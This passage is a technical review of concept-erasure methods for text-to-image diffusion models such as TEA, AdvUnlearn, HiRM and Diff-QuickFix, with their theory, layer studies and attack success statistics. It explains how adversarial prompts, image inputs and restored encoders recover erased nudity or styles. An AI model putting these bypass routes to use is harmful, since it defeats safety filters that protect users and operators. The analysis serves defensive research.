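A large divergence doesn't mean the model is unsafe, however. A classifier might separate the two sets by a harmless difference, such as the concept prompts mentioning women more often. The bound holds for any encoder, but it may be of little use for AdvUnlearn's, because AdvUnlearn trains toward ESD's reversed noise prediction, not toward the embedding of a safe prompt. Its concept embeddings could be easy to recognise and still never lead to nudity.

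The H-divergence comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and must work on another. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives the usual bound on the error with the new data. The bound has three terms: the error on the old data, the divergence, and the error of the best single classifier for both kinds of data, which cannot be estimated. If no classifier does well on both, making the two kinds look alike does not help. An advantage of leaving the denoiser frozen is that TEA's bound does not include this third term, because the same denoiser turns both kinds of embedding into images and $h$ is one function for both.

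### How TEA trains the encoder

The bound suggests that training should move concept embeddings closer to safe ones and keep the safe ones where they were. For nudity, Farashah and colleagues had a language model write 50 concept prompts and five anchor prompts for each. An anchor keeps the setting but drops the concept. For example, one anchor for "female nude ballet dancer" is "ballet dancer in leotard stretching".

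Each round of training has three steps:

1. The current encoder processes a batch of concept prompts and anchors.
2. A discriminator, a small two-layer network, looks at one output vector at a time and estimates the probability that it came from a concept prompt. The optimiser improves the discriminator on this task.
3. The discriminator stays fixed while the optimiser changes the encoder to fool it.

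The encoder's loss is

$$\mathcal L = \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{concept}}\big[-\log(1-\mathcal D(v))\big]+\lambda_{\text{pres}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{anchor}}\big[1-\cos(v,v_0)\big].$$

Here $v$ is an output vector, $\mathcal{D}(v)$ is the discriminator's estimate and $v_0$ is the original encoder's vector at the same position. The weights are 0.5 and 1.0 for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the discriminator's estimate is 0.9 for "forest" in "a nude woman in a forest", that vector adds 2.30 to the first average. An estimate of 0.5, which is no better than chance, adds 0.69.

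The theory uses a slightly different adversarial loss from the one used in training. Its loss, $\log\mathcal D(v)$, has a gradient that shrinks as the discriminator's estimate approaches 1. At an estimate of 0.99, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score is 0.01 for this loss and 0.99 for the training loss, so the encoder still gets a strong signal during training.

The second average is the preservation loss, which penalises changes in the direction of the anchors' vectors but not in their length. Without it, training to fool the discriminator could move those vectors toward the concept.

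Pairing each concept prompt with an anchor only ensures that the two sets cover similar scenes, so that the concept is the main difference the discriminator can detect. No loss term compares a prompt with its own anchor. Farashah and colleagues also built anchors by deleting the concept word without adding clothing ("woman standing at the beach"). Erasure was nearly as strong, which suggests that the encoder isn't simply learning to replace nudity with dresses.

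The anchors pass through the current encoder, not the frozen original. When Farashah and colleagues used fixed anchor vectors instead, the discriminator soon became too accurate to give the encoder useful gradients. One likely reason is that the discriminator can then use any side effect of training to tell the concept vectors from the anchors, even one unrelated to nudity.

The discriminator evaluates every word of the prompt because attention spreads the concept to later positions. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that name the concept, the attack success rate on MMA's prompts rose from 1.20% to 28.30%. They explain that the frozen denoiser can still extract the concept from any unaligned position. The same reasoning applies to the padding after the prompt, which the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.x receives as input but the discriminator does not evaluate. Changes to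 the shared weights probably affect the padding too, but no term in the loss requires this.

### What the equilibrium result assumes

Farashah and colleagues also prove that this game has an equilibrium at which the two sets of embeddings are identically distributed. Let $q_c(z)$ and $q_a(z)$ be the shares of concept prompts and anchors whose embedding is $z$. The best possible discriminator outputs

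$$\mathcal D^*(z)=\frac{q_c(z)}{q_c(z)+q_a(z)}.$$

If 30% of concept prompts and 10% of anchors share an embedding, for instance, the best estimate for it is 0.75. Against this discriminator, the encoder's loss in the theory is

$$-\log 2+\mathrm{KL}\Big(q_c\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{q_c+q_a}{2}\Big).$$

The KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the loss is lowest when $q_c = q_a$. The optimal discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, the divergence is zero for every class of classifiers, and the bound becomes $R_{\text{concept}} \le R_{\text{safe}}$.

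The proof assumes that the discriminator can be any function and that some encoder can make the two distributions equal while changing the anchors' embeddings by no more than a set amount. Real training departs from both assumptions. An unlimited discriminator could separate any two embeddings that differ, however slightly. The encoder's loss would then be 0 as long as no concept prompt shared an embedding with an anchor, so moving the concept prompts' embeddings closer to the anchors' would not lower it. TEA's small discriminator avoids this problem, but the theorem does not cover small discriminators.

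The theorem also concerns the embedding of a whole prompt, while the actual discriminator receives one vector at a time. For example, prompts might have two positions and only two possible vectors, A and B. If concept prompts give AA or BB equally often, and anchors give AB or BA equally often, each position contains A half the time in both sets. A discriminator that receives single vectors can then do no better than chance, but a network that receives both positions, as the denoiser does, can separate the sets perfectly.

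The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee that training reaches it. With 250 pairs, batches of 32 and two passes through the data, the encoder gets about 16 updates. The theorem shows that the objective is sensible, but we would have to measure whether a particular encoder has reached the equilibrium.

### Two different adversaries

AdvUnlearn and TEA both train the text encoder against an opponent, but the opponents do different jobs.

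| | AdvUnlearn | TEA |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A search for a prefix that restores the concept | A discriminator that tells concept vectors from anchor vectors |
| Opponent's loss depends on | The denoiser's noise predictions | The encoder's output vectors |
| Aim for concept prompts | ESD's reversed noise prediction | Vectors that the discriminator takes for safe ones |
| Protection for harmless prompts | Noise predictions on 243 retain prompts | Output vectors on 250 anchors |
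| Bound on the concept risk | None | An average over prompts |

AdvUnlearn's attack runs the denoiser, so it concentrates on differences that affect the picture. TEA never runs the denoiser during training, so its discriminator penalises any difference it can detect, including harmless ones, and can miss some that the denoiser responds to. However, AdvUnlearn can train only against the prefixes its search finds.

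### An average over prompts does not cover the worst prompt

The bound limits the average risk across prompts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. A concept risk of 6% could mean that every prompt produces nudity 6% of the time, or that six prompts in 100 always produce it and the other 94 never do.

An attacker can also use a prompt outside the original set. The inequality still holds for a single attack prompt, but the attacker chooses that prompt after training, and TEA has done nothing to make its divergence small. A guarantee against every prompt would require that no input makes the encoder produce an embedding from which the denoiser generates the concept. Neither TEA nor AdvUnlearn comes with a proof of this. AdvUnlearn's search targets the problem more directly, but it covers only a small region of possible prompts.

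Starting noise raises a similar problem, since $h$ is an average over random draws of the noise and some users can choose the noise themselves. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that erased models could still generate the concept from starting noise that was reasonably likely to come up by chance.

### The measured divergence depends on the classifier

Computing the bound requires the divergence for a class that includes the threshold classifiers on $h$, which would have to predict what the whole denoiser will generate. Farashah and colleagues instead estimate the divergence with a linear classifier applied to the average of a prompt's vectors. A stronger classifier may separate concept prompts from anchors even when this one fails, so a measured divergence of 0.1 doesn't establish the 6% limit from the earlier example.

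Experiments with other kinds of network give reason for caution. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to detect a demographic attribute. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards still recovered part of the attribute. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes the same failure with logistic regression as the new classifier.

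*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that this can happen even when training achieves its objective. It constructs one encoder that has removed an unwanted feature and another that has kept it. The adversary is equally accurate on both, but the encoder that kept the feature does better on the main task. The pressure to keep the feature is weaker in TEA because no main task rewards keeping information about nudity in concept prompts. Even so, a discriminator's failure to detect the concept does not prove that the concept is gone.

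### The denoiser keeps the concept

Training only the text encoder leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser can still generate the concept. Anyone with the model's files can recover the original model by putting the original text encoder back. The protection is therefore stronger in a hosted service that accepts only text than in a model people can download. Farashah and colleagues' threat model excludes attackers who modify the weights.

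A hosted service loses part of this protection if it also accepts images. In *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, Das, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave erased models an image of the unwanted concept and an empty prompt, and the models reconstructed it. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on erasure methods without adversarial training and obtained reproduction rates above 90%.

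Both groups tested methods that edit the U-Net, so changing the denoiser does not by itself close this route. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model directly in *TINA+* (2026). With an empty prompt, they recovered nudity in 86.44% of cases from ESD and 92.37% from AdvUnlearn, while their study's best text attack on AdvUnlearn reached only 23.24%. But reconstructing a picture is imperfect evidence that a model retains a concept. Xiang and colleagues found that even a randomly initialised U-Net could do it under some procedures, and they designed theirs to suppress such false positives.

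*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between steering a model away from a concept and destroying its ability to produce it. Encoder training can only do the former. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues ran the original model for 10 of 50 denoising steps and had erased models finish the picture. A classifier recognised the concept in 78.0% of pictures when the unedited model finished them, 36.9% with ESD-u, and only 3.2% with gradient ascent, which trains the U-Net directly to make the concept less likely. Training the denoiser can thus remove an ability that encoder training has to leave in place, but gradient ascent also reduced accuracy on unrelated concepts to 52.2%, compared with 70.4% for ESD-u.

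## Studies of the model's internals: where in the text encoder a concept is held

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a stack of 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. A method that trains the encoder can change all 12 blocks or only some. One reason Zhang and colleagues gave for choosing the encoder was that a study had traced visual concepts to a single layer in it. Their own experiments showed that changing the first layers is enough for some concepts but not for nudity.

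### Causal tracing

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that carry a concept from the prompt to the picture. They adapted causal tracing, which other researchers had used to find where language models store facts. For a caption such as "airplane in the style of van gogh", the method compares three runs:

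1. In the clean run, the model draws the caption as usual.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise on the token embeddings of "van gogh" makes the model lose the style.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but one layer's output comes from the clean run.

Under this method, an output is a causal state if restoring it alone brings the style back. Basu and colleagues repeated the restored run for one layer after another. In the text encoder they restored a layer's output at one word position at a time, while in the U-Net they restored a whole layer's output at every denoising step.

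Basu and colleagues measured a layer's effect by how much restoring it raised the CLIP score between the picture and the original caption. If the corrupted picture scores 0.20, for example, and the restored one 0.29, the layer's effect is 0.09. To set a threshold for recovery, they had people judge the pictures for ten prompts per attribute and used the layers that passed. They then applied this threshold to 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions.

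The text encoder had only one causal state, the output of the first self-attention layer at the last word of the subject ("gogh" in the example). This held for all four attributes and for the larger CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the U-Net, causal states were spread over many of the 70 layers and differed between attributes. Restoring the U-Net's first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects, colours or actions, while restoring a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network brought back only actions.

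The encoder result may partly reflect how the test works. A repair in the first layer comes before attention has carried much of the noise to other positions, and every later block can use the repaired output. A repair in the eighth block changes one layer's output at one position, after the noise has already spread. However, causal tracing on GPT-style language models pointed to MLPs in the middle of the network, so the method doesn't always favour the first layer.

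In another experiment, Basu and colleagues restored one early U-Net layer and replaced the whole prompt embedding with noise in all later cross-attention layers. The model still drew the object in their examples. The encoder's single causal state is therefore a place where the model picks up the concept's name, while the U-Net can draw the object from its own activations.

### Diff-QuickFix edits one matrix

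If a concept passes through one layer, changing that layer should be enough to remove it. Diff-QuickFix, the editing method that Basu and colleagues built on their finding, changes a single matrix at the end of the first self-attention layer. To erase Van Gogh's style, it makes the layer treat "Van Gogh" as if the prompt said "painting". The new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{i}\|W k_i - v_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|W-W'\|_2^2,$$

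where $W'$ is the original matrix. Each $k_i$ is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last word of the concept, and $v_i$ is the output that the original matrix gives for the replacement. The weight $\lambda$ keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit needs no training steps and takes less than a second. With one pair of vectors the solution is

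$$W = W' + \frac{(v-W'k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda+\|k\|_2^2}.$$

Suppose $W'$ is the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, the input vector for "Van Gogh" is $k=(1,0)$, the one for "painting" is $(0,1)$, and $\lambda = 0.25$. The edited matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(0.2, 0.8)$, which is mostly "painting", and still leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged.

On styles and objects, the edit lowered CLIP scores for the erased concept about as much as methods that fine-tune the U-Net did. Basu and colleagues also removed 50 artists' styles at once, which lowered the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Applying the same edit to the self-attention layers of the other 11 blocks did not remove the concept. This supports the tracing result, because the only layer where the edit worked was also the one that could restore a concept.

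Nudity was harder to erase than styles or objects. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested Diff-QuickFix on 931 of the I2P prompts. The share of pictures with nudity fell from 24.81% to 7.09%, but the CLIP score on harmless captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. They attribute the damage to the kind of concept, because a style or an object usually has a name, while nudity often comes from a combination of cues such as posture and how much skin is visible.

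### Removing a name and resisting an attack

The formula for one pair also shows why an edit can work on ordinary prompts and fail against an attacker. For any other vector $x$ that reaches the matrix, the output changes by

$$(v-W'k)\,\frac{k^{\top}x}{\lambda+\|k\|_2^2}.$$

The change is large if $x$ points in a similar direction to $k$ and zero if they are at right angles. An attacker can therefore look for words whose vectors have little in common with "Van Gogh" in the first layer but still lead the rest of the model to his style. Basu and colleagues found such a prompt without optimisation. Their edited model withstood most paraphrases, including "A house in the style of Dutch artist with one ear", but not "Starry night painting", which shares no words with the artist's name. They expected an optimised prompt could also succeed, because the U-Net still contains the concept.

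Lee and colleagues later found that under such an attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, the Diff-QuickFix model produced nudity in 53.52% of cases, compared with 78.17% for the original model. The edit reduced nudity by 71% on ordinary I2P prompts but by only 32% under attack.

Causal tracing and Diff-QuickFix use prompts chosen in advance, but an adversary chooses the prompt after seeing the edited model. To resist such an adversary, the encoder has to block other routes to the concept as well as the usual one. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the encoder must be trained to do this. They ran AdvUnlearn for nudity, training the first $N$ layers and freezing the rest, for several values of $N$. As $N$ grew, the attack success rate fell and the CLIP score dropped slightly. Training only the first layers did not make the model robust enough. For styles and objects, however, training the first layer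 alone gave satisfactory robustness and image quality.

Zhang and colleagues describe the nudity result as contrary to the causal tracing study, though they note that the earlier study had no adversary. Both results can be true, because the encoder may normally pick up a concept's name in its first layer even if changing that layer leaves an attacker other ways to reach the concept. That would also fit the difference between the tasks, since "Van Gogh" and "church" are names, while many prompts that lead to nudity don't name it.

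The experiment doesn't establish that the later layers matter because of their position. Zhang and colleagues always added layers from the front, so including later layers also meant training more weights. Training only the last few layers would have helped to separate the effect of position from that of the number of weights trained. UnlearnDiffAtk could also use more tokens when attacking nudity than when attacking styles and objects, so the attacks were not equal.

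### Loose features early, full meanings late

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) offer one reason why later layers could matter. They took the vectors after a given block of the encoder, applied the encoder's final normalisation step, and gave the result to the image network as if it were the finished prompt embedding. The picture shows what the image network can make of the prompt at that stage. They did this after every fourth block in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP encoder, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5, a language model trained on text alone. People and GPT-4V answered about 66,560 questions on the pictures, such as whether an object appeared in the right colour.

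Toker and colleagues found that DeepFloyd could draw simple prompts from earlier layers of the text encoder than prompts that combine concepts. It drew "A cow" from layer 8, "A yellow dolphin" from layer 16 and "A pink snail and an orange donut" only from layer 24, the last layer they tested. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced clouds as frosting, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud. They call the early stages a "bag of concepts", in which the parts are present but the relations between them are missing. Rare animals also needed more layers than common ones.

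If nudity depends on how several words combine, such as "woman" and "bath", the first block may process those words before the encoder has fully combined them. Changing either word's vector there enough to prevent nudity could spoil the images from many harmless prompts.

But the evidence is weaker for CLIP than for T5. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the first recognisable picture of a rare animal already looked much like the final one, and later layers mostly refined it. Neither model studied uses the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The image networks were also trained only on finished prompt embeddings, so layer 4 may contain a concept in a form they can't use, even if the picture it produces is meaningless.

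### HiRM changes the first block and sets its target at the last

Lee and colleagues combined the two findings in a method called HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection). They reasoned that the first block is the right place to make the change, but that the last block is the right place to judge its effect. HiRM therefore trains only the first block and calculates the loss from the last one. For a prompt $x$ that names the concept, the basic version, HiRM-R, minimises

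$$\mathcal L(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t^{(L)}-c\,\hat r_t\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector at position $t$, $T$ is the number of positions, and $\hat r_t$ is a random unit vector. $c$ sets the target's length and is 500 in the experiments. The gradient passes back from the last block through the 11 frozen blocks above the first, and training changes only the first block's weights. Minimising this loss moves the concept's vectors towards meaningless ones.

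For nudity, the only training prompt is a list of words such as "naked", "topless" and "buttocks". HiRM has no inner attack or retain set, and it never runs the U-Net during training. Its only protection for harmless prompts is that it trains few weights for a short time. Taken literally, the sum includes the marker that opens every prompt, whose output vector is the same for all prompts.

A second version, HiRM-S, replaces the random target with a meaningful one. For a style or an object, the target is the vector of a broader or different concept, as in Diff-QuickFix. Nudity has no obvious replacement, so Lee and colleagues use a technique from the Ring-A-Bell attack to estimate a direction for it, comparing prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment". They then subtract this direction from the embedding of a nudity prompt to get the target.

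#### Moving the target from layer to layer

Lee and colleagues tested their choice of the last block as the target of HiRM-R by moving the target to other blocks while keeping the trained weights in the first. Within each block, the target could be the output of the attention layer or of the MLP. The table gives the share of the 931 I2P prompts that still produced nudity, followed by the CLIP score on 1,000 harmless captions. The original model's values are 24.81% and 0.310.

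| Block with the target | Target at the attention output | Target at the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not reported | 0.75%, 0.187 |
| 2 | 3.65%, 0.258 | 0.32%, 0.187 |
| 3 | 1.72%, 0.272 | 0.86%, 0.180 |
| 4 | 3.76%, 0.275 | 2.26%, 0.228 |
| 10 | 4.40%, 0.301 | 11.60%, 0.300 |
| 11 | 3.54%, 0.295 | 4.83%, 0.296 |
| 12 | 2.47%, 0.301 | 13.10%, 0.300 |

Targets in early blocks removed nearly all nudity but badly degraded other images. With the target at the first block's MLP, the CLIP score fell to 0.187, close to EraseDiff's 0.180. Targets in late blocks kept the score near the original model's. Lee and colleagues explain the damage with the "bag of concepts" idea, in which early vectors hold basic features that many unrelated prompts share. With a loss at the last block, the first block can keep those features as long as the encoder's final representation changes.

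The final method targets the attention output of block 12. Late targets clearly work better than early ones, but the order among the late attention outputs is less certain. Repeating the chosen setting with five random seeds gave nudity rates from 2.04% to 3.33%, so the 3.54% for block 11 is hardly different. In some cases, the type of output mattered more than the exact block. In block 12, moving the target from the attention output to the MLP output raised the nudity rate from 2.47% to 13.10%.

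A change in the first block also reaches the end of the encoder. Lee and colleagues listed the 50 most active neurons for "Van Gogh" before and after erasure. About 8 of the 50 stayed the same in the first block and about 12 in the last (overlaps of 0.09 and 0.14, as a share of all neurons on either list). The lists for other styles changed little.

#### One block was enough for HiRM

HiRM-R reduced the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk to 22.54%, and HiRM-S reduced it to 19.01%. These results are hard to reconcile with AdvUnlearn's layer test, in which training only the first layers left the model vulnerable to attacks that elicit nudity. The success rates can't be compared directly, because the same attack succeeded against the original model 78.17% of the time in the HiRM tests and 100% of the time in the AdvUnlearn tests. Still, HiRM shows that changing one block can make attacks that elicit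 nudity much less successful, even without adversarial training.

The losses may explain the difference. AdvUnlearn penalises any change in the noise predictions for its retain prompts, which limits how far the first layers can move. HiRM has no such penalty and pushes the concept's vectors towards distant targets. If so, the number of layers robustness requires depends on both the training objective and where the encoder holds the concept. Running HiRM's loss with more blocks, or AdvUnlearn's with different retain weights for each depth, would test this.

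### How far the concept spreads through the prompt

Farashah and colleagues estimated the divergence between concept prompts and anchors at every layer of the encoder, before and after training with TEA. They trained their linear classifier on each layer's averaged vectors and converted its error rate $\varepsilon$ on unseen prompts into a distance, $2(1-2\varepsilon)$. The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (50% error) and 2 when it makes no errors.

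In the original encoder, the classifier could separate the two sets at every layer. This is consistent with a single causal state, because a concept can be detectable in a layer whose output alone would not restore it. Some of the separation is trivial, because concept prompts contain words such as "nude" that the anchors lack, and the average includes the vectors of those words. A high distance in the early layers may therefore reflect only the difference in wording.

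TEA reduced the distance between concept prompts and anchors at every transformer layer, most strongly in the last ones. As a control, the distance between concept prompts and unrelated COCO captions stayed close to 2, so training had not simply made all prompts alike. DES, another method that trains the text encoder, reduced the distance to the anchors less than TEA did. Yet the two were almost equally robust on three sets of attack prompts, with average attack success rates of 1.18% for DES and 1.14% for TEA. An encoder can evidently resist these attacks while its concept prompts remain easier to recognise, so the distance is a poor guide to robustness.

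A second experiment tested whether changing only the vectors of the words that name the concept is enough. Farashah and colleagues marked those words by hand in every training prompt and retrained TEA, applying the discriminator's loss only to those words and leaving the other settings unchanged.

| Positions that TEA aligns | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
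| Concept words only | 28.30% | 0.00% | 6.99% | 42.89 | 0.309 |
| All words | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 46.50 | 0.307 |

Aligning only the concept words did slightly less damage to harmless images but left the model much easier to attack with MMA's prompts. Farashah and colleagues say these attacks work because attention has already spread the concept to other words. In T5, attention runs in both directions, so these can include words before "nude" as well as after it. Some prompts also express the concept through the whole sentence, with no particular word to mark.

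The result fits this explanation, but restricting the loss also gives the encoder fewer vectors to learn from, which could weaken the erasure by itself. Aligning an equal number of randomly chosen words would help separate the two effects. The comparison with causal tracing also depends on which layer each method targets. Diff-QuickFix can act on a single word because it edits the first layer, before the concept has spread much to other words. TEA applies its loss to the encoder's output, after that spreading, so the loss has to cover the whole prompt.

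### What tracing says about the encoder and the U-Net

The original argument for targeting the text encoder was that a concept sits in one place there but is scattered across the U-Net. Some of the same researchers weakened both claims in a follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), which repeated causal tracing on newer models. They found a single causal state in the encoder only when a model used one CLIP encoder by itself. They found none in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. In the U-Nets, only about 5% of SDXL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strong causal states.

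A different intervention, LocoGen, tests the U-Net's cross-attention layers. It gives most of them the embedding of a prompt that names an artist, and gives a few neighbouring layers the same prompt with the word "painting" instead of the name. If the style disappears from the picture, those few layers control it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two neighbouring layers controlled a style. In SDXL, three of the 70 layers controlled a style and five controlled an object. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers varied with the prompt. Editing the key and value matrices in the layers LocoGen identified removed styles and objects from most of the models.

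The 2023 study's finding that most cross-attention layers were not causal does not contradict LocoGen's results, because the two methods measure different things. Causal tracing identifies layers that can restore a concept after noise has hidden it, while LocoGen identifies layers that the model needs to take the concept from the prompt. A concept can be recoverable from many places in the U-Net and still enter it through a few, so the scattered causal states don't prove that the U-Net can't be edited precisely.

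These studies give a practical reason to try modifying the encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, changing one small part of it is enough to alter how the model responds to a concept's name, and HiRM shows that such a change can also provide some robustness. But the tracing experiments use ordinary captions and an unaltered model, so they identify only the layers that normally carry a concept. An attacker can search for inputs that produce the concept through other layers. Causal tracing therefore doesn't show whether the encoder is easier to defend than the U-Net, which would require testing trained models under attack.

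## Controlled experiments: the same training applied to the U-Net and to the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test of nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained either the U-Net or the text encoder, with or without the inner attack and with or without the retain loss, and attacked each finished model with UnlearnDiffAtk. Their paper gives results for five of the eight possible configurations. A run with neither addition is plain ESD, and a run with both is AdvUnlearn.

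| Part trained | Inner attack | Retain loss | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | No | No | 100% | 16.70 |
| U-Net | No | No | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| U-Net | Yes | No | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| U-Net | No | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| U-Net | Yes | Yes | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | No | No | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| Text encoder | Yes | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Text encoder | No | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
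| Text encoder | Yes | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 |

On the U-Net, the inner attack lowered the ASR by 30 points and raised FID by 8. Adding the retain loss reversed most of the FID increase but also raised the ASR by 21 points. The full method left the U-Net's ASR only 8 points lower than plain ESD did, with slightly worse images.

The results for the text encoder were quite different. Even without adversarial training, plain ESD gave it the lowest ASR in the table, 3.52%, but FID rose to more than three times the original model's. As with EraseDiff, some of this apparent robustness may just be damage to the model. Adding the inner attack and the retain loss together mainly improved image quality, lowering FID to 19.34, but it also made the model easier to attack, raising ASR to 21.13%.

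*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) argues that the damage occurs because the ESD loss was designed for the U-Net, and using it to train the encoder changes the denoising process so much that images from harmless prompts get worse. The paper criticizes AdvUnlearn on these grounds, but the criticism fits the plain ESD encoder better, because AdvUnlearn's retain loss removes most of the damage measurable by FID.

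The fairest comparison in the table is between the two AdvUnlearn rows. With the same losses and nearly the same FID, the trained encoder has about a third of the U-Net's ASR. A poorly chosen retain weight $\gamma$ is unlikely to explain the gap. The U-Net run with the attack but no retain loss, which corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, still had an ASR of 43.48%, twice the encoder's, and a much worse FID. Unless the results change erratically in between, no smaller weight would lower the U-Net's ASR to the encoder's.

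Other settings could still favour the encoder. The slides for the conference talk, *NeurIPS2024 AdvUnlearn Presentation* (2024), describe the smaller encoder as easier to fine-tune. If the larger U-Net needs more training, stopping both after the same number of iterations puts it at a disadvantage. Training the U-Net for longer, or with its own learning rate, would test this.

The table also reports only FID for image quality. AdvUnlearn on the text encoder has a CLIP score of 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD on the U-Net, so its images match their prompts less closely. Zhang and colleagues give no CLIP score for AdvUnlearn on the U-Net, so the two versions of AdvUnlearn could differ on this measure despite their near-equal FIDs.

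### Sampling error in the nudity test

Most of the nudity results are whole multiples of 1/142, which suggests a test of 142 prompts. If so, the attack succeeded on 104 prompts against ESD on the U-Net, 92 against AdvUnlearn on the U-Net, 30 against AdvUnlearn on the encoder and 5 against ESD on the encoder. The exception is 43.48%, which would be 61.7 prompts out of 142 but fits 60 out of 138, so that run may have used slightly fewer prompts.

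With so few prompts, a different selection could have given noticeably different rates. For a measured rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, the Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that the measurement supports:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 30 successes in 142, the interval runs from 15% to 29%. The gap between the two AdvUnlearn models is far larger than this uncertainty. Its size is 44 points, with a 95% interval of about 33 to 54.

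The improvement on the U-Net from 73.24% to 64.79% is much less certain. It amounts to 12 prompts. If we treat the two tests as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7324\times0.2676+0.6479\times0.3521}{142}}\approx 0.055,$$

and the 95% interval runs from a deterioration of 2 points to an improvement of 19. But both models presumably faced the same prompts, so a paired comparison would be more informative. If every prompt that defeated AdvUnlearn also defeated ESD, all 12 disagreements would favour AdvUnlearn, and a sign test would give a p-value of 0.0005. At the other extreme, 50 prompts could have defeated only ESD and 38 only AdvUnlearn, for a p-value of about 0.24. The published totals are consistent with both.

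Further tests suggest that the improvement is real but small. *AEGIS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared ESD with AdvUnlearn on the U-Net for erasing nudity, using three attacks on each of two versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Model and attack | ESD | AdvUnlearn on the U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4, P4D | 87.94% | 80.14% |
| SD 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk | 73.24% | 64.79% |
| SD 1.4, Ring-A-Bell | 69.72% | 59.86% |
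| SD 2.1, P4D | 82.39% | 74.65% |
| SD 2.1, UnlearnDiffAtk | 73.94% | 58.45% |
| SD 2.1, Ring-A-Bell | 40.85% | 35.21% |

AdvUnlearn did better in all six comparisons, by 6 to 15 points. The comparisons are not independent, because the attacks were run on the same few trained models and the second row repeats figures from Zhang and colleagues.

None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. AdvUnlearn draws random prefixes and retain prompts, so a second run with the same settings would produce a somewhat different encoder. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per configuration and no spread across runs.

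### Varying the retain loss and the attack

Zhang and colleagues also varied AdvUnlearn's settings one at a time when training the text encoder. The default settings are a retain weight of 0.3, filtered COCO names and the prefix attack. The alternative attacks either replace the concept's token embeddings or add a perturbation to them.

| Change from the default | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
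| Retain weight 0.1 | 13.18% | Not reported | 0.282 |
| No change | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Retain weight 0.7 | 36.63% | Not reported | 0.300 |
| Replacement attack | 36.63% | 19.39 | 0.298 |
| COCO names without the filter | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| Additive attack | 45.07% | 19.60 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet names with the filter | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet names without the filter | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |

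A higher retain weight improves fidelity to the prompt but reduces robustness. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 lifts the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 and nearly triples the ASR. FID varies by less than one point across the runs with a reported FID, so the CLIP score is the more sensitive measure of damage here.

Several of the other changes may only have the same effect as adjusting the retain weight. The prefix attack gives a lower ASR than the replacement attack, at 21.13% against 36.63%. But with a retain weight of 0.7, the prefix attack also gives 36.63%, with almost the same CLIP score as the replacement attack. The prefix attack may therefore erase more strongly at a given retain weight without offering a better trade-off. The additive attack and the ImageNet names raise the ASR further, again with CLIP scores close to 0.300. A fair test would adjust the retain weight for each variant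 until the CLIP scores matched, then compare ASRs.

The effect of filtering the COCO names is harder to explain this way. Leaving out the filter raised the ASR by 17 points and the CLIP score by only 0.003. Raising the retain weight to 0.7 reduced robustness by about as much but improved the CLIP score by 0.010. The retain sets contained equal numbers of prompts, so size doesn't explain the filter's effect. The result supports the explanation that unfiltered prompts can teach the encoder to preserve some of what it should erase. With ImageNet names, the filter lowered the ASR by only 6 points, or nine prompts, which is within sampling error.

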